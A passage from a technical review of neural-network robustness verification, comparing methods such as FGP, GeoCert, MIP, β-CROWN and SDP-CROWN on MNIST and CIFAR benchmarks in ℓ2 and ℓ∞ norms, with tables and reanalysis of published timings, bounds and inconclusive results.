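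The improvement was smaller on image classifiers that require neuron splits. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN verified 119 instances without clipping, 126 with clipping, and 131 with both clipping and cutting planes. At most 168 of the instances could be robust.

*E-Globe* (2026) tightens both the upper and lower bounds on the smallest margin, and uses activation patterns to choose the splits. If the upper bound falls below zero, an adversarial example exists and no further splitting is needed.

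### Why linear bounds are loose in ℓ2

Nearly all of these results are for ℓ∞. In ℓ2, the formula for the last step is equally simple, but the lines for the hidden neurons fit badly. CROWN chooses each neuron's lines from that neuron's own range, as if every neuron could reach the end of its range at once, which is possible in an ℓ∞ box but not in an ℓ2 ball.

In Example B, the upper lines for the two neurons add up to a plane above the sum of the ReLUs. The plane touches that sum only where each neuron is at an end of its range, which happens at the four corners of the square around the ball. Each corner is 1.41 from the origin, outside the ball, so the plane is higher than it needs to be everywhere inside the ball.

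*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that in n dimensions the bounds can be too loose by a factor of √n, because the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. FGP visits regions outside the ball for a similar reason, since it tests each hyperplane separately.

### Semidefinite relaxations and SDP-CROWN

Semidefinite programming can represent constraints that involve several neurons at once. Its unknowns form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues and whose entries stand for products of pairs of neuron values. A constraint on the sum of squares, such as the ℓ2 ball, then becomes linear in the matrix entries. But the matrix has about n² entries for n neurons, and solving the program takes time that grows roughly as n³. Chiu and colleagues consider these methods impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

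The extra precision of semidefinite verifiers has not always justified their longer running time. Wang and colleagues compare results on 200 images for one MNIST network in ℓ∞. Plain CROWN certified 1% of the images, and a semidefinite verifier certified 43.4% but needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, stopped early, certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds.

SDP-CROWN takes a formula from the semidefinite relaxation and puts it into ordinary bound propagation. It keeps the slopes that CROWN has chosen and recalculates only the constant. Suppose the pre-activations z lie within ℓ2 distance ρ of a centre ẑ, the ReLU outputs have weights cᵢ, and CROWN's slopes are sᵢ. Then for any λ > 0,

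c₁ReLU(z₁) + … + cₙReLU(zₙ) ≥ sᵀz + h,

h = −½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ],

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − sᵢ − λẑᵢ, sᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0),

where both norms are Euclidean. The verifier optimises λ together with the α's. This adds one parameter per layer, where a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n².

For Example B, the weights are −1, the slopes are −0.55, the centre is (0.1, 0.1) and ρ is 1. The constant in CROWN's bound is −0.99. At the best value of λ, about 0.636, the formula gives −0.726 instead, which raises the bound on the margin from −0.178 to 0.086. This bound equals the exact minimum and certifies the input without a split. In the version with 20 neurons and C = 7, the same calculation gives 0.53, which is also the exact minimum. Branching on CROWN's bounds needed about 29,000 cases for that version.

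These examples suit the formula unusually well, because the first-layer weights only shift the ball. Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant is the best possible for a single layer of ReLUs when the ball is centred at zero. For deeper networks they rely on experiments. They tested 200 images per network, and the table gives the share that each method certified in ℓ2, along with the share that survived an attack, which is an upper limit:

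| Network | CROWN with optimised α | β-CROWN | Product of layer Lipschitz constants | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5% | 36% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 2.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

The large CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN took an average of 73 seconds per image on it, and β-CROWN took 289. On the small fully connected network, β-CROWN certified slightly more images than SDP-CROWN because it had time to branch, but it took 302 seconds per image while SDP-CROWN took 2.5. A full semidefinite relaxation certified 53% of images on the small network, almost the upper limit, but needed about 20 minutes per image.

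Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks in this comparison to have small Lipschitz constants, since otherwise few inputs would have been certifiable in ℓ2. This training favours methods that limit how fast the scores can change. It explains why simply multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes about a second in total, easily beats β-CROWN on the large networks. SDP-CROWN's lead over β-CROWN may therefore be smaller on networks without this training.

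*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) addresses the harder case of networks trained without this restriction. A layer's weights generally stretch a ball into an ellipsoid. Describing the ellipsoid exactly would again require the large matrix that makes semidefinite programming slow, so the method instead incorporates constraints from the ellipsoid into the linear bounds and keeps CROWN's layer-by-layer calculation.

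## Which method decides more inputs in a fixed time

No published test appears to compare FGP, an exact solver and GPU branch and bound on the same networks in the same norm. The evidence comes from separate comparisons, mostly by researchers testing their own methods, and their results conflict even for the older tools. In the 2021 version of their paper, Fromherz and colleagues found GeoCert about nine times as fast as mixed-integer programming (MIP) on a small MNIST network. Jordan and colleagues, who developed GeoCert, had found MIP faster.

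### FGP, GeoCert and MIP in ℓ2

Fromherz and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and gave each verifier 120 seconds per image to decide whether the network was robust within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25. The network mnist20x9 is an MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the other names follow the same pattern. Fromherz and colleagues trained the networks adversarially, using an attack to alter the training images at every step. They let the attack move an image by up to 2.5, ten times the distance tested, because they wanted a larger share of images to be verifiably robust. They ran FGP in its full-queue variant, which keeps searching after an inconclusive boundary.

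| Network | Method | Median time (s) | Robust | Not robust | Unknown | Timed out | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | FGP | 0.012 | 87 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.82 |
| | GeoCert | 10.99 | 82 | 9 | – | 9 | 0.77 |
| | MIP | 97.02 | 58 | 9 | – | 33 | 0.54 |
| mnist20x6 | FGP | 0.174 | 79 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 0.74 |
| | GeoCert | 78.93 | 49 | 9 | – | 42 | 0.44 |
| | MIP | over 120 | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 0.00 |
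| mnist20x9 | FGP | 7.389 | 44 | 16 | 3 | 37 | 0.42 |
| | GeoCert | over 120 | 10 | 10 | – | 80 | 0.10 |
| | MIP | over 120 | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 0.00 |
| mnist40x3 | FGP | 6.712 | 54 | 6 | 3 | 37 | 0.51 |
| | GeoCert | over 120 | 16 | 11 | – | 73 | 0.16 |
| | MIP | over 120 | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 0.00 |

FGP decided the most images on all four networks. On mnist20x3 it decided 95 images and GeoCert decided 91, so someone who can allow two minutes per image would gain little from the faster method. The gap was larger on the harder networks, where FGP decided 88 images to GeoCert's 58 on mnist20x6, 60 to 20 on mnist20x9, and 60 to 27 on mnist40x3.

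FGP also left many images undecided. Fromherz and colleagues attacked the correctly classified images that no method had decided, and counted those on which the attack failed as possibly robust. This puts the highest possible VRA at 0.82 for mnist20x9 and 0.89 for mnist40x3, compared with the 0.42 and 0.51 that FGP reached. Nearly all of the gap comes from timeouts. With only 100 images, each VRA could also differ from the network's true value by up to about ten percentage points, although the comparison between methods is more reliable because they were all tested on the same images.

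MIP's poor result does not seem to be due to careless use of the tool. Fromherz and colleagues point out in their 2020 preprint that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake themselves reported 100 to 1,000 seconds per problem on an MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons.

### How large the speed-up is

Fromherz and colleagues report a speed-up of two to four orders of magnitude over exact tools. On mnist20x3, the ratio of medians is about 920 for GeoCert and 8,100 for MIP, the latter just short of four orders. On mnist20x6, it is about 450 for GeoCert and at least 690 for MIP.

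On the two hardest networks, the medians don't establish that FGP is even two orders of magnitude faster than GeoCert. GeoCert timed out on more than half of the images, so its median is only known to exceed 120 seconds. Dividing 120 seconds by FGP's median gives a lower bound on the speedup of 16 on mnist20x9 and 18 on mnist40x3. The true speedups may be in the hundreds, but the experiment stopped GeoCert too early to measure them.

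A median also does not reflect how long the slowest images take. The one image on which FGP timed out on mnist20x3 took 10,000 times the median time. On mnist20x9, FGP's 37 timeouts alone took 74 minutes, while GeoCert cannot have spent more than 200 minutes on all 100 images. FGP was therefore at most 2.7 times as fast in total time. The time limit lowers this ratio by cutting off GeoCert's longest runs, but the ratio is the relevant figure for someone who has to process a whole test set under such a limit.

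The 2020 preprint shows that median time and the number of decisions can rank two methods in opposite orders. It used a 60-second limit and different networks, including one with three layers of 20 neurons. On that network, GeoCert's median was 4.8 seconds and MIP's was 48, but MIP decided 80 of the 100 images and GeoCert only 74. GeoCert was quick on the easy images but ran out of time on more of the hard ones.

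### The same networks in ℓ∞

Solvers did better when Fromherz and colleagues repeated the test in ℓ∞ with ε = 0.01, comparing FGP with GeoCert and with ERAN in its complete mode. They describe FGP as still faster than the complete tools, but ERAN decided every input, so FGP could at best have tied it on the number of inputs decided.

The preprint contains a similar result for Marabou. Since Marabou cannot handle ℓ2, Fromherz and colleagues gave it the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25, which for MNIST has radius 0.25/28, or about 0.009. They report that FGP was 1.4 to 100 times as fast, even though its ball was much larger. The 1.4 comes from a network with three layers of 40 neurons, where the median times were 3.1 seconds for FGP and 4.3 for Marabou. On that network, Marabou decided all 100 images within a minute each, while the basic version of FGP used here decided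 57, returned "unknown" for 16 and timed out on 27.

This shows that solvers in 2020 could handle networks of this size when the ball was a small ℓ∞ box, but the two problems differ too much for it to prove that Marabou is better. In these tests, FGP has a clear advantage only for ℓ2, where its rivals needed to solve quadratic programs.

### GeoCert's and LayerCert's own tests

Jordan and colleagues set GeoCert and MIP a harder task, which was to find the exact robustness radius, and let both run to completion. They used 128 images and two networks that only had to tell the digit 1 from 7. One network had hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons, and the other had two layers of 20. The times are averages in seconds:

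| Hidden layers | Norm | GeoCert | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ∞ | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ2 | 4.79 | 4.03 |
| 20, 20 | ℓ∞ | 4.03 | 0.69 |
| 20, 20 | ℓ2 | 21.85 | 5.83 |

MIP was faster every time, by a factor of 1.2 to 5.9. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that MIP is typically faster at finding the exact radius. They argue that GeoCert is still useful if the user has to stop it early, because it has a valid lower bound at every moment.

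GeoCert and MIP each ran for five minutes per image on a network with three layers of 20 neurons, which was not enough time for either to finish. For the five images reported, GeoCert's lower bounds on the ℓ2 radius were 2.25, 1.36, 1.62, 2.50 and 2.40, and MIP's were 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2.

MIP's numbers are round because it could only check one ε at a time, and the test tried 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. After certifying 2, it moved straight to 4, so no value in between could be recorded. A finer sequence might have narrowed the gap. GeoCert also had a head start, because its Lipschitz potential let it begin from the bound found by Fast-Lip, a quick incomplete method. On the second image, Fast-Lip had already certified 1.32, and five minutes of searching raised this only to 1.36.

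Lim and colleagues compared LayerCert with GeoCert on 12 networks, again for the digits 1 and 7, with 100 images and a limit of 1,800 seconds each. They stopped a search once it had certified a radius of 0.3 in ℓ∞ or 3.0 in ℓ2. The table gives averages for three of these cases, using the version of LayerCert with both kinds of added bounds:

| Network | Norm | GeoCert: time (s) | GeoCert: programs solved | LayerCert: time (s) | LayerCert: programs solved |
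|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 | ℓ∞ | 212.3 | 3,298 | 22.6 | 613 |
| 3 layers of 20 | ℓ2 | 6.2 | 96 | 1.6 | 41 |
| 4 layers of 50 | ℓ2 | 279.2 | 106 | 5.4 | 45 |

On the network with three layers of 20 neurons, LayerCert was nine times as fast in ℓ∞ but just under four times as fast in ℓ2. On four layers of 50, it was 52 times as fast, although it solved only 2.3 times fewer programs. Lim and colleagues attribute part of the difference in ℓ2 times to their solvers. The two faster solvers often failed on quadratic programs, and the code then switched to a much slower one. Each timeout also counts as 1,800 seconds, so a few hard images can dominate an average.

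The number of programs solved depends less on the choice of solver, but timeouts can distort it too. Under the ℓ∞ norm, on a network with three layers of 50 neurons, basic LayerCert solved 3,132 programs on average and GeoCert solved 1,567. The theorem that LayerCert never needs more programs than GeoCert covers only completed searches, and every method timed out on some images here. LayerCert is faster, so it solved more programs before the time limit.

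### Why the results disagree

GeoCert's time depends heavily on how far it has to search. In the test by Jordan and colleagues, the average ℓ2 radius was about 1.6, more than six times the distance of 0.25 that Fromherz and colleagues checked. GeoCert can stop at 0.25 if it only needs to check robustness within that distance.

Two networks in the 2020 preprint give a rough idea of how much this matters. They classify the digits 1 and 7 and have the same hidden layers as those of Jordan and colleagues. At ε = 0.25, GeoCert's median times were 0.68 and 0.46 seconds, compared with averages of 4.8 and 21.9 seconds for the full radius. The training and the machines also differed, so the shorter search explains only part of the drop. FGP was still about 30 times as fast as GeoCert on these two networks, with medians of 0.020 and 0.015 seconds. However, with a limit of 20 seconds per image, FGP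 decided 199 of 200 images and GeoCert decided 198.

Having more classes also adds work for both methods. With ten classes instead of two, GeoCert may have to solve nine decision-boundary programs per region instead of one, and MIP has to rule out nine other classes instead of one.

Differences in training probably explain much of the sharp drop in MIP's performance between the two papers. Jordan and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push many weights to zero. Smaller weights give narrower bounds, which leave MIP with fewer unstable neurons. Fromherz and colleagues list no such penalty in the training recipe for their MNIST networks. Their networks were also deeper, and bounds usually get wider with each layer.

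Hardware and solvers also differed. FGP ran on a Tesla K80 graphics card, while the methods it was compared with relied on solvers that run on an ordinary processor. Lim and colleagues limited their tests to one processor core, with no graphics card, and replaced the commercial solver Gurobi in GeoCert's code with open-source solvers.

A change of solver, machine and trained weights can change GeoCert's time on nearly the same task by a factor of two to six. Lim and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons using the same settings as Jordan and colleagues. In ℓ∞, GeoCert took 22.9 seconds per image with plain distance ordering and 11.1 with the Lipschitz potential, compared with 4.0 in the original paper. In ℓ2, it took 10.5 and 9.8 seconds, compared with 21.9. MIP's lead of 4.0 to 4.8 seconds on one network is therefore too small to mean much, but variation of this size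 would not explain FGP's lead of several hundred times over GeoCert.

The speedups over GeoCert also can't be divided to estimate how much faster FGP is than LayerCert, because they come from different networks. LayerCert was about four times as fast as GeoCert on one ℓ2 network, and FGP was 920 times as fast as GeoCert on another. LayerCert gains most where GeoCert has to solve many programs, and at ε = 0.25 GeoCert may have few to solve. Neither paper reports a test of FGP against LayerCert, and Lim and colleagues leave a detailed comparison with branch and bound to future work.

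### How far rankings depend on the network

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) argues that weak comparisons of this kind are common in the field. Developers usually test a verifier on a few benchmarks, often ones they created for that purpose, and it is often unclear how they chose the rival methods. As a result, several methods are claimed to be the state of the art although nobody has compared them directly.

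Their own study is much broader. It tests eight complete verifiers on 79 published networks, with 100 images per network and an hour per image, and used about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time. They ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user would. The study covers only ℓ∞ and does not include FGP, so it cannot show where FGP would rank, but it does show how much a ranking can change from one set of networks to another.

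König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives the detailed results. The table shows how many problems each tool solved at ε = 0.012 on ReLU networks without pooling layers, out of 2,500 for each dataset:

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
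| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

All three GPU tools use branch and bound, but BaDNB ranked last among them on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. Among the CPU tools, nnenum, which passes sets of possible values through the network, fell from second on MNIST to last on CIFAR-10.

Technical faults, rather than slow algorithms, caused many of these failures. BaDNB failed on many MNIST problems because it did not support the network's structure or had some other fault. On CIFAR-10, each CPU tool stopped with such an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 problems. Neurify could not read many of the MNIST networks because it required the image data in a different shape. These failures matter to users, but a better interface could prevent them without changing the underlying method.

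The two datasets also differ in how many of the answers were "robust". At least one GPU tool solved each of 2,308 MNIST problems, and 2,180 of those answers were "robust". On CIFAR-10 the total was 2,364, but only 102 of the answers were "robust". BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 therefore mostly reflects how often it found adversarial examples. The MNIST results are more useful to someone who needs certificates.

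The ranking of the tools can also change with the radius ε. On MNIST, Marabou solved far fewer problems than most of the other CPU tools at small values of ε, but it matched or beat them at the largest values, up to 0.04. Fromherz and colleagues used a single ε per norm for these MNIST networks, so we can't tell from their tables whether FGP would still lead at a larger radius.

König and colleagues conclude that no single verifier is best and that the top tools complement each other. They measure this partly by marginal contribution, the number of problems that only one of the tools can solve. Among the GPU tools on MNIST, MN-BaB accounted for 69% of the combined marginal contribution, or just 18 problems, and α,β-CROWN for none, even though it solved the most problems overall. Running all three GPU tools would have solved 61 more MNIST problems than α,β-CROWN alone, a gain of under 3%,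 and 32 more CIFAR-10 problems than BaDNB alone. Adding other tools therefore helps little once the user has picked the right one for a dataset, but picking the wrong one can leave hundreds of problems unsolved.

Combining CPU tools helped a little more on CIFAR-10. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 problems with half an hour each per problem, whereas Neurify alone solved 915 with an hour per problem.

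König also compares the tools at equal cost. At the cloud prices used, an hour on a GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much as an hour on a small CPU machine, so the GPU tools got about 77 seconds per problem instead of an hour. The GPU tools were still the most cost-efficient in many cases. However, Marabou made the largest marginal contribution on the MNIST ReLU networks when König combined the results for nine values of ε.

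FGP also needs a GPU to reach its published speed, so the same price ratio allows a rough cost comparison. Dividing by that ratio reduces FGP's lead over GeoCert in median time from a factor of about 920 to 20 on mnist20x3, and from about 450 to 10 on mnist20x6. On mnist20x9 and mnist40x3, the proven speed-ups of 16 and 18 are smaller than the price ratio, so the published medians don't show that FGP was cheaper there. The prices are for different machines from those in the experiment, so only the order of magnitude matters.

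### FGP and GPU branch and bound in ℓ2

An ℓ2 comparison between FGP and a GPU verifier such as α,β-CROWN would matter most today, but none seems to have been published. The ℓ∞ rankings are a poor substitute because, as Chiu and colleagues point out, linear bound propagation is provably tight in a certain sense for an ℓ∞ box of inputs but loses this property for an ℓ2 ball.

Recent ℓ2 work has focused on larger networks and better bounds. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, from November 2026, reports results on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without Lipschitz regularisation. Its method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound. The paper's review of related work covers semidefinite relaxations and bound propagation but not region-by-region search.

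MIP failed on the networks of Fromherz and colleagues. This is weak evidence about how a modern GPU verifier would perform on them, because one such verifier, β-CROWN, processes cases far faster than verifiers that call a solver for each case.

These networks are also narrow, which limits how loose the linear bounds can get. In ℓ2, the bounds for a layer of n neurons can be too loose by a factor of up to √n, which is about 4.5 for 20 neurons and 6.3 for 40, though the looseness can build up over several layers. For a convolutional layer with more than 10,000 neurons, the factor can exceed 100. Branching would also have relatively few neurons to split, at most 180 on mnist20x9 and 120 on mnist40x3.

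A GPU verifier might therefore decide many of the 37 images on which FGP timed out for each of these networks. A test of this would be easy to set up, since Fromherz and colleagues have published their code, their training settings and the indices of all 100 images.

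## What inconclusive answers and loose bounds cost

Researchers disagree about whether a fast method that sometimes returns "unknown" is good enough. Fromherz and colleagues think it usually is, because FGP was seldom inconclusive on images that GeoCert could decide in the time allowed, and because a slower method can take over when FGP returns "unknown". Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, worry more about the inconclusive cases. They consider systems in which a verifier checks every input the network receives, and an input without a certificate triggers a fail-safe, such as aborting or asking a human expert. An "unknown" on a robust input is then a false alarm. Păsăreanu is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is mainly about how the answers will be used, not how the methods behave.

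An "unknown" lowers the VRA measured on a test set only if the image is robust and correctly classified. If the image has an adversarial example within ε, no sound verifier could certify it.

### How often FGP is inconclusive

In its basic form, FGP stops at the first decision boundary it can't settle. The full-queue variant keeps searching for an adversarial example. The table gives the number of unknowns per 100 MNIST images in ℓ2 with ε = 0.25, and the number of timeouts with the full queue:

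| Network | Unknown, basic version | Unknown, full queue | Timed out, full queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| mnist20x6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| mnist20x9 | 16 | 3 | 37 |
| mnist40x3 | 9 | 3 | 37 |

The full queue removes 25 of the 40 unknowns, but it can't raise VRA, because it never turns an "unknown" into "robust". Each of those 25 images was either found non-robust or timed out. On mnist20x3 only one image timed out, so at least two of the three were non-robust. On mnist20x9, some of the 13 may have gone from a quick "unknown" to a timeout.

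The variant adds time only on images where the basic version would have stopped without an answer. With a limit of 120 seconds per image, it adds at most 14 minutes to the whole run on mnist20x3 and 32 minutes on mnist20x9. The extra time may be worthwhile for users who want counterexamples, but not for those who only want certificates.

On mnist20x3, FGP's VRA was within two percentage points of the highest value that attacks had left possible. Incompleteness therefore cost almost nothing there.

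FGP is inconclusive more often in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. On the same four networks with ε = 0.01, it returned "unknown" for 23 of 400 images, compared with 15 in ℓ2 with the full queue. In 784 dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball's volume is smaller by a factor of about 10²⁰⁷, so a larger ball can't be the reason. Fromherz and colleagues incorrectly describe the two volumes as roughly the same.

ERAN's complete mode decided every image in the ℓ∞ test, which makes it possible to work out what FGP missed. The last two networks in the table classify Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing:

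| Network | FGP: robust | FGP: not robust | FGP: unknown | FGP: timed out | ERAN: robust | ERAN: not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | 94 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| mnist20x6 | 95 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 97 | 3 |
| mnist20x9 | 84 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 92 | 8 |
| mnist40x3 | 91 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 96 | 4 |
| fmnist100x6 | 85 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| fmnist100x10 | 92 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 94 | 6 |

FGP certified 541 of the 565 robust images, or 96%, but found adversarial examples for only 14 of the 35 non-robust ones. Its main weakness in ℓ∞ is therefore finding adversarial examples, many of which an ordinary attack could find quickly.

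An "unknown" from FGP is also some evidence that an image is non-robust. On these networks, only 6% of all the images were non-robust, compared with 21 of the 45 (47%) that FGP left undecided. On mnist20x3, five of the six undecided images were non-robust.

### Unknowns and timeouts

In the ℓ2 test, FGP with the full queue left 97 of 400 images undecided, returning "unknown" on 15 and timing out on 82. GeoCert never returns "unknown", but it timed out on 204. Timeouts were a much bigger problem than incompleteness, even for FGP, which is incomplete.

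For the user, the practical difference between the two is that an "unknown" usually arrives sooner, which leaves time to try another method.

Recent results on harder networks also suggest that giving up early can be a good policy. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) compares its method, Hybrid MILP, with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, which were allowed up to 2,000 seconds per image. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN left 50% of the images undecided, nnenum 44% and Hybrid MILP 13%. Hybrid MILP averaged 46 seconds per image, while the other two averaged more than 1,000.

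If α,β-CROWN ran for the full 2,000 seconds on the half of the images it left undecided, those images account for 1,000 seconds of its 1,026-second average, and it decided the others in under a minute each on average. Hybrid MILP must have stopped early on most of its undecided images, because otherwise they alone would have added 260 seconds to its average. Hybrid MILP's advantage was smaller on a CIFAR-10 network, where it left 11% of images undecided and α,β-CROWN left 20%, with similar running times.

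A quick inconclusive answer may reflect a limit of the tool rather than a hard input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers on a benchmark of neural-network code with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts were timeouts, but almost a third came in the first few seconds, apparently because many tools rejected the problem. Giving the same tool more time won't help in those cases, though a different tool might.

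Better methods and faster machines should make timeouts less common. *SART* (2026), which uses fewer binary variables for unstable neurons, reports a timeout rate 7% to 22% lower than MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier. Bosman and colleagues reuse information from earlier runs when the radius, input or network changes, which let a solver finish some problems that it could not solve from scratch within the time limit. Faster machines would not remove FGP's unknowns, however. Removing them requires a change to the method, such as using a solver for the doubtful boundaries.

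### How loose the quick bounds are

A verifier that computes a lower bound on the robustness radius always returns a number, but the number may be much too small. Fromherz and colleagues compared FGP's lower-bound variant with Fast-Lin. FGP ran for 60 seconds per image on three networks that were large enough that it rarely finished. Fast-Lin always took less than two seconds. Each row of the table is one network:

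| FGP: mean bound | Fast-Lin: mean bound | Fast-Lin's bound divided by FGP's (median over images) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 0.078 | 0.329 |
| 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.693 |
| 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.035 |

Fromherz and colleagues describe their bounds as 3 to 25 times larger, but the median ratios give factors of about 3.0, 1.4 and 29. The 25 probably comes from rounding the median ratio of 0.035 up to 0.04, and the lower end of 3 omits the factor of 1.4, from the network on which Fast-Lin did best.

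FGP's advantage is smaller in the means, where its bound is 1.5 to 4 times as large as Fast-Lin's. Images with large bounds affect the mean most, and Fast-Lin seems to do comparatively well on those. On the network in the last row, Fast-Lin's bound was less than 4% of FGP's for about half of the images, but its mean bound was a quarter of FGP's.

The exact radius is known for only four of the images, so FGP's bounds on the others may be loose too. On those four, FGP reached a decision boundary and the projection onto it was a real adversarial example, so FGP's bound is exact. Fast-Lin's bound was 4% to 15% of the true radius on three of them and 0.8% on the fourth. The four are not a representative sample, because they happened to have a boundary that FGP could reach, but they show that Fast-Lin's bound can be less than a hundredth of the true radius.

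Whether the tighter bound justifies at least 30 times as much computation depends on the distance the user needs to certify. All the means in the table are well below 0.25, the distance used in the yes-or-no tests, so on average neither method would certify that distance. Fast-Lin is also an old baseline, and CROWN improves on it by up to 26%. That improvement would close much of the gap on the network where the bounds differ by a factor of 1.4, but hardly any of it where they differ by a factor of 29.

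On other networks, quick bounds can be fairly tight. Jordan and colleagues ran Fast-Lip, a method based on Lipschitz constants, on two small networks for which they had computed the exact radii. Its bounds averaged about 82% of the exact radius in ℓ2 and 71% in ℓ∞, and each took roughly a hundredth of a second to compute. These networks had at most 70 hidden neurons, and their training penalised large weights.

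Loose bounds can also make one network look much less robust than another when it isn't. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, in ℓ∞ with ε = 0.1. One was trained with a bound from linear programming and the other with a bound from semidefinite programming. A linear-programming verifier certified 82% of images on the first network and 42% on the second, but a tighter semidefinite verifier certified 88% on both.

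### Bounds that improve with time

In the five-minute test by Jordan and colleagues, GeoCert started from Fast-Lip's bound on each image and raised it by between 3% and 28%. Each row gives the ℓ2 bounds for one image:

| Fast-Lip | GeoCert after five minutes | GeoCert's gain over Fast-Lip | MIP after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.782 | 2.251 | 26% | 2 |
| 1.319 | 1.356 | 3% | 1 |
| 1.501 | 1.620 | 8% | 1 |
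| 1.975 | 2.499 | 27% | 2 |
| 1.871 | 2.402 | 28% | 2 |

For a user with a fixed ε, a larger bound matters only if it exceeds that ε. Fast-Lip already certifies all five images at ε = 1.25, so the extra five minutes would be wasted. At ε = 2, Fast-Lip certifies none of them, while GeoCert and MIP certify the same three.

A bound that improves during the run is more useful than a yes-or-no answer when the user doesn't know in advance which ε matters or how much time is available. If a yes-or-no run at ε = 2 times out, the user learns nothing about ε = 1.9, whereas GeoCert has a valid lower bound on the radius whenever the user stops it. GeoCert also lowers an upper bound on the radius each time it reaches a nearer piece of the decision boundary. The gap between the two bounds is the most that a longer run could add to the lower bound.

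FGP's lower-bound variant can also be stopped at any time, but its bound may stay below the true radius no matter how long the user waits, whereas GeoCert's bound keeps rising until it is exact. In Example A, the FGP variant's bound ends at 0.6, although the radius is 2.

### Cheap checks first, exact checks last

Most inputs are easy for some quick method, so a user can save the slow methods for the rest. Mangal and Păsăreanu propose doing this while the network is in use. If the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of the one it receives, no one can have changed its answer by altering the original input by up to ε, because the original is also within ε of the altered copy.

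Their cascade starts with a sound but incomplete check based on the network's Lipschitz constant. If this fails, an attack looks for an adversarial example, and if the attack fails too, Marabou makes the final check.

Marabou can't represent an ℓ2 ball, so Mangal and Păsăreanu use it to check two boxes. An adversarial example in the largest box inside the ball is also in the ball, and a certificate for the smallest box around the ball also covers the ball. If Marabou finds neither, the input remains undecided.

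They tested the cascade on an MNIST network and on a network from SafeSCAD, a project on self-driving cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver. The SafeSCAD network estimates from sensor data how alert the driver is. The table gives the share of inputs that each stage decided, out of 10,000 for MNIST and 11,819 for SafeSCAD:

| Network | ε | Lipschitz check certifies | Attack succeeds | Marabou decides | Undecided |
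|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| SafeSCAD | 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| SafeSCAD | 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

The cascade ran Marabou on 0.77% of inputs in the easiest case and about 12% in the hardest. Mangal and Păsăreanu conclude that an exact check is practical because the cascade rarely has to run it.

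The same results cast doubt on whether the exact check was worthwhile. It was meant to prevent false alarms by certifying robust inputs that the Lipschitz check had missed. Marabou did this for only 0.02% of the SafeSCAD inputs at ε = 0.05, or about two inputs, and never in the other three cases. Every other time it reached an answer, it found an adversarial example, so the system would have needed its fail-safe anyway.

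The use of boxes partly explains this. At ε = 1.58, the outer box around an MNIST image contains every possible image, so Marabou could certify an input only if the network put every image in the same class. Some of the undecided inputs may therefore be robust. But only about 330 of roughly 43,600 checks were undecided, so without Marabou the false-alarm rate would have been below 1%.

The incomplete check probably did so well mainly because Mangal and Păsăreanu trained both networks to satisfy the same Lipschitz bound that the cascade checks first. Without this training, many more robust inputs would probably reach the later stages, where an exact check could prevent more false alarms.

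FGP could replace Marabou in such a cascade and would handle the ℓ2 ball directly. The MNIST network has 112 hidden neurons, about as many as mnist40x3, on which FGP timed out for 37 of 100 images at ε = 0.25. FGP might therefore time out often at ε = 1.58, unless the Lipschitz training also makes the network easier to search.

### How much time a cascade saves

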